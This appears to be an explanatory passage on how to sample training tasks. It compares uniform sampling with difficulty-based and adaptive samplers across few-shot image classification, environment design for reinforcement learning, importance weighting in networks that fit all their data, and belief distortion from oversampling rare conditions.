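Research on few-shot image classification seems to favour sampling that is uniform over the difficulty of tasks, rather than over the tasks themselves. Each task in this field is called an episode, and ordinary training draws its classes and images uniformly, so every possible episode is equally likely. *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (2021) compared this with a rule that makes each level of difficulty equally likely.

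The paper defines an episode's difficulty as the model's loss on it. Under ordinary sampling, difficulty roughly follows a bell curve, so most episodes are of medium difficulty. The new rule flattens this curve within 2.58 standard deviations of the mean, which covers about 99 per cent of episodes. Episodes more than two standard deviations harder than average rise from about 2 per cent of the total to 11 per cent, but equally easy ones rise by the same amount, so the easier and harder halves keep equal shares.

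Searching for episodes of a given difficulty would be slow, so the method draws episodes as usual and changes their weights in the loss. It multiplies each loss by the target density divided by the density under ordinary sampling. An episode of average difficulty gets a weight of about 0.5, and one two standard deviations harder or easier gets about 3.6. Unequal weights make the gradient noisier. A large batch weighted this way has an effective sample size, by the standard measure, of about 40 per cent of its actual size.

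The comparison included three other rules: training only on the easier half of the episodes, only on the harder half, or on gradually harder episodes. The table shows average percentage accuracy for one learning method and network on two collections of photographs, with one or five labelled images per class.

| Episodes favoured | Mini-ImageNet, one | Mini-ImageNet, five | Tiered-ImageNet, one | Tiered-ImageNet, five |
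|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling) | 52.85 | 62.11 | 60.01 | 72.75 |
| Easier half | 53.35 | 63.55 | 60.03 | 74.65 |
| Harder half | 52.65 | 70.15 | 55.44 | 75.97 |
| Gradually harder | 53.21 | 65.89 | 60.37 | 75.32 |
| All difficulties equally | 54.27 | 70.85 | 60.27 | 78.36 |

Sampling evenly over difficulty was the best rule, or statistically tied with the best, in 19 of 24 combinations of data, network, learning method and number of images. Ordinary sampling was best or tied in ten, sampling gradually harder episodes in nine, and sampling only the easier or only the harder half in four each. Ordinary sampling therefore came second overall, ahead of training on hard episodes alone.

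The even rule also helped on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as birds, aircraft and textures. It beat ordinary sampling in 49 of 64 tests and lost in three. With FEAT, a stronger learning method, the gains shrank to between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

These are average accuracies over randomly drawn test episodes, so they don't show which rule gives the best accuracy on the worst episodes. They do show that matching the test distribution isn't always the best way to train, even when the goal is average accuracy. The paper suggests that the even rule acts as a regulariser by forcing the model to separate classes well at every level of difficulty.

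The effect of sampling evenly over difficulty depends on how difficulty is distributed. In Bronstein and colleagues' driving log, nearly all segments were easy, so a similar rule shifted most of the training to the hardest tenth. In image classification, it increased the weight of the easiest and hardest examples equally. A developer would have to plot the distribution of difficulty to know which effect the rule will have.

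### Hard tasks from a short memory

In *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022) found that models trained on a restricted variety of tasks could match those trained with uniform sampling, and that samplers designed to increase variety brought no significant improvement. Uniform sampling is thus hard to beat on some image benchmarks, perhaps because many of the tasks teach the same features.

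One of the samplers from that work stores the hardest tasks encountered so far, takes half of each batch from this memory and draws the other half at random. Wang and colleagues tested it on classification with one example per class. On ImageNet-CI, its accuracy on the worst tenth of tasks was 77.1 per cent, compared with 80.4 for uniform sampling, and its average accuracy was 88.8 per cent, compared with 91.2. Two methods that weighted tasks by their gradients also did worse than uniform sampling on both measures in this dataset.

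The memory held only ten tasks, so half of the training may have repeated a few examples. On the worst tenth, the sampler did worse than uniform sampling in three of the six image collections and better in the other three. The gradient-based methods did better than uniform sampling in five of the six, and sampling by predicted difficulty, which could draw on fresh tasks at every step, did better in all six. The method used to find hard tasks can therefore matter more than the decision to favour them.

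### Environment design against plain randomisation

*Unsupervised environment design* methods generate or select training environments as an agent learns. Many aim for environments with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. Impossible environments have no regret, so in theory these methods avoid them.

PAIRED, introduced by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues in 2020, estimates regret with a second agent. It rewards an adversary for designing environments where the second agent does well and the first does badly. *Prioritised level replay* stores environments and more often replays those where the agent mispredicted its return, on the assumption that it still has something to learn there.

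PAIRED did far worse than uniform sampling in every row of the earlier table. Greenberg and colleagues used the settings from the original PAIRED paper, which were chosen for other problems, and their uniform baseline used a specialised meta-learning method. The result shows that PAIRED did not transfer well to these robots, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how PAIRED chooses environments.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the scores used in practice to estimate regret tracked the agent's success rate instead. As a result, agents spent much of their training on environments they had already mastered. In a simulated robot-navigation problem, leading environment-design methods did no better than plain domain randomisation.

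Their alternative scores each environment by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Like the prompt samplers described earlier, it favours tasks that the agent solves about half the time, and it gives mastered and impossible environments a score of zero. It outperformed the existing methods on several problems where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Plain randomisation had kept up with earlier adaptive methods because they estimated poorly which environments were worth practising, and a better estimate restored the advantage of adaptive sampling.

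The score is also zero for a solvable environment that the agent has never solved. The sampler therefore has to keep drawing new environments at random, with no guarantee that practice in other environments will lead to a first success. It also needs several attempts per environment to estimate p, which takes longer when simulation is slow.

### Networks that fit all their training data

When a neural network is large enough to fit every training example, giving rare tasks more weight in the loss can affect only which of several solutions that fit the training data perfectly is reached, and sometimes it has no effect on the solution.

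Suppose a model with three parameters is trained on two examples. The common example requires θ₁ + θ₃ = 0 and the rare one requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 10. Infinitely many settings satisfy both. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero with small enough steps, always converges to θ₁ = 3.33, θ₂ = 6.67 and θ₃ = −3.33, whether the rare example has 1 per cent of the weight or 50 per cent. The weights change only the path and speed of training, so the trained model makes the same predictions on new examples whichever weights are used.

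*What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) found a similar pattern in deep networks. The weights influenced the model early in training, but their effect faded as training continued. A penalty on large parameters restored some of that effect. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) studied networks that fitted every group in the training data but failed on new examples from the rarest groups. Minimising the worst group's training loss didn't help by itself, because that loss was already close to zero. It worked much better when combined with a strong penalty on large parameters or with stopping training early.

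The later paper *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traces part of the problem to the choice of loss. With the usual classification loss, training on separable data moves towards a boundary that does not depend on the weights. The paper shows that with losses whose tails shrink more slowly, the weights can affect the boundary even when the network fits all the data.

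This applies most directly to a fixed data set that the model sees many times, such as a driving log. Drawing rare examples from it more often has the same limitation as raising their weights, because both lead to the same solution once the model fits every example. New rare examples would still help, since they add constraints on the model.

A simulator can supply a new task for every episode, so a policy can't reach zero loss by memorising a fixed list of tasks. The policy also rarely performs perfectly across the whole range of tasks. When it doesn't, the sampling rate affects how much it learns about each part of the range and which parts it does worse on to do better on others. If the policy eventually masters the whole range, the sampler affects only how long that takes.

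Few-shot classification falls between these cases. The smallest experiments in *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* had about 10¹⁶² possible episodes, all built from the same limited set of images. Loss weights still changed accuracy by up to 8.7 percentage points. The paper kept the model checkpoint that did best on validation episodes, which works like early stopping and may have preserved the weights' effect.

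### False beliefs about hidden conditions

Sampling hard conditions more often can also train a policy to act as if those conditions are common. This matters when the policy can't observe the condition directly and has to infer it.

Suppose one road in 100 is icy. Every icy road looks shiny, and so does one in ten of the others. The chance that a shiny road is icy is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9 per cent.

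If the sampler makes half of the training roads icy, the same calculation gives a 91 per cent chance that a shiny road is icy. Suppose the penalty is 1 for slowing down and 5 for failing to slow down on ice. In real use, driving normally on a shiny road has an expected penalty of 0.46, so the policy should not slow down. In training, the expected penalty is about 4.5, so the policy learns to slow down on every shiny road, which more than doubles its expected penalty on those roads in real use.

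Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) analyse this distortion in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, SAMPLR, lets the sampler choose useful situations but trains the agent on outcomes that reflect the true probabilities of whatever the agent cannot observe. The corrective loss weight described earlier is a simpler remedy, which restores the original objective but brings back some of the noise. If the policy can observe the condition, for instance through a reliable ice sensor, the distortion largely disappears.

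Training on a distorted share of icy roads sometimes produces the right behaviour. Raising the share from 1 to 50 per cent affects this decision in the same way as multiplying the loss on ice by 99. If the original loss understated the severity of a failure on ice, the policy's extra caution may be justified. If such a failure carried a loss of 1,000 units, the policy would slow down at either share. Oversampling does harm when the loss already reflects the full severity, because the danger is then counted twice.

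Uniform sampling doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. In the earlier list of ten driving scenarios, it made ice far more common than it is on most roads. A sampler avoids this problem only if it matches the task frequencies in deployment or is suitably corrected for the difference.

### Choosing a sampler and keeping a uniform share

Uniform sampling is a sensible choice when tasks are about equally difficult, because favouring some over others then gains little. It is also safer when the estimates of difficulty are poor, when many tasks may be impossible, or when the policy is still too weak to learn from hard tasks. It can be the best preparation for an unknown shift in how often equally difficult tasks occur, as in the search for a hidden goal. If the aim is the best average performance and the uniform distribution matches real use, another sampling method is worth using only if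 it speeds up learning or improves generalisation.

The case for practising hard tasks more often is strongest when the policy masters most of the range early and that skill doesn't carry over to the rest. Both conditions held for the weak engines in Mehta and colleagues' lander. The designer also needs a reasonable way to recognise tasks the policy can still improve on, and enough different ones to fill a batch.

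Designers seldom know all of this in advance, so many samplers combine uniform and difficulty-based sampling. In Wang and colleagues' meta-learning experiments with robots, the sampler drew 30 candidates for a batch of 20. It kept ten at random and chose the other ten from the remaining 20 by predicted difficulty and uncertainty. Wang and colleagues report that this mixture made training more stable. RoML lets the designer reserve any share for the original distribution, and DRATS keeps each task's probability above a set minimum.

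A reserved share puts a limit on what the sampler can neglect. If a share u of the draws comes from the original distribution, every task keeps at least u times its original probability. When losses are never negative, this gives

original mean loss ≤ (mean loss on the mixed draws) / u.

The policy's mean loss on the original tasks can't exceed 1/u times its mean loss on the mixture. The corrective weights can't exceed 1/u either, which keeps rare but heavily weighted tasks from dominating an update. This bound is 2 when u = 0.5 and 10 when u = 0.1.

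The random draws also give an unbiased estimate of average performance during training, and they show when the policy has begun to forget a task that the sampler had stopped choosing. However, they leave less time for hard tasks. With half of the draws reserved, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the original distribution can get at most 50.5 per cent of the training, which is still about 50 times its original share.
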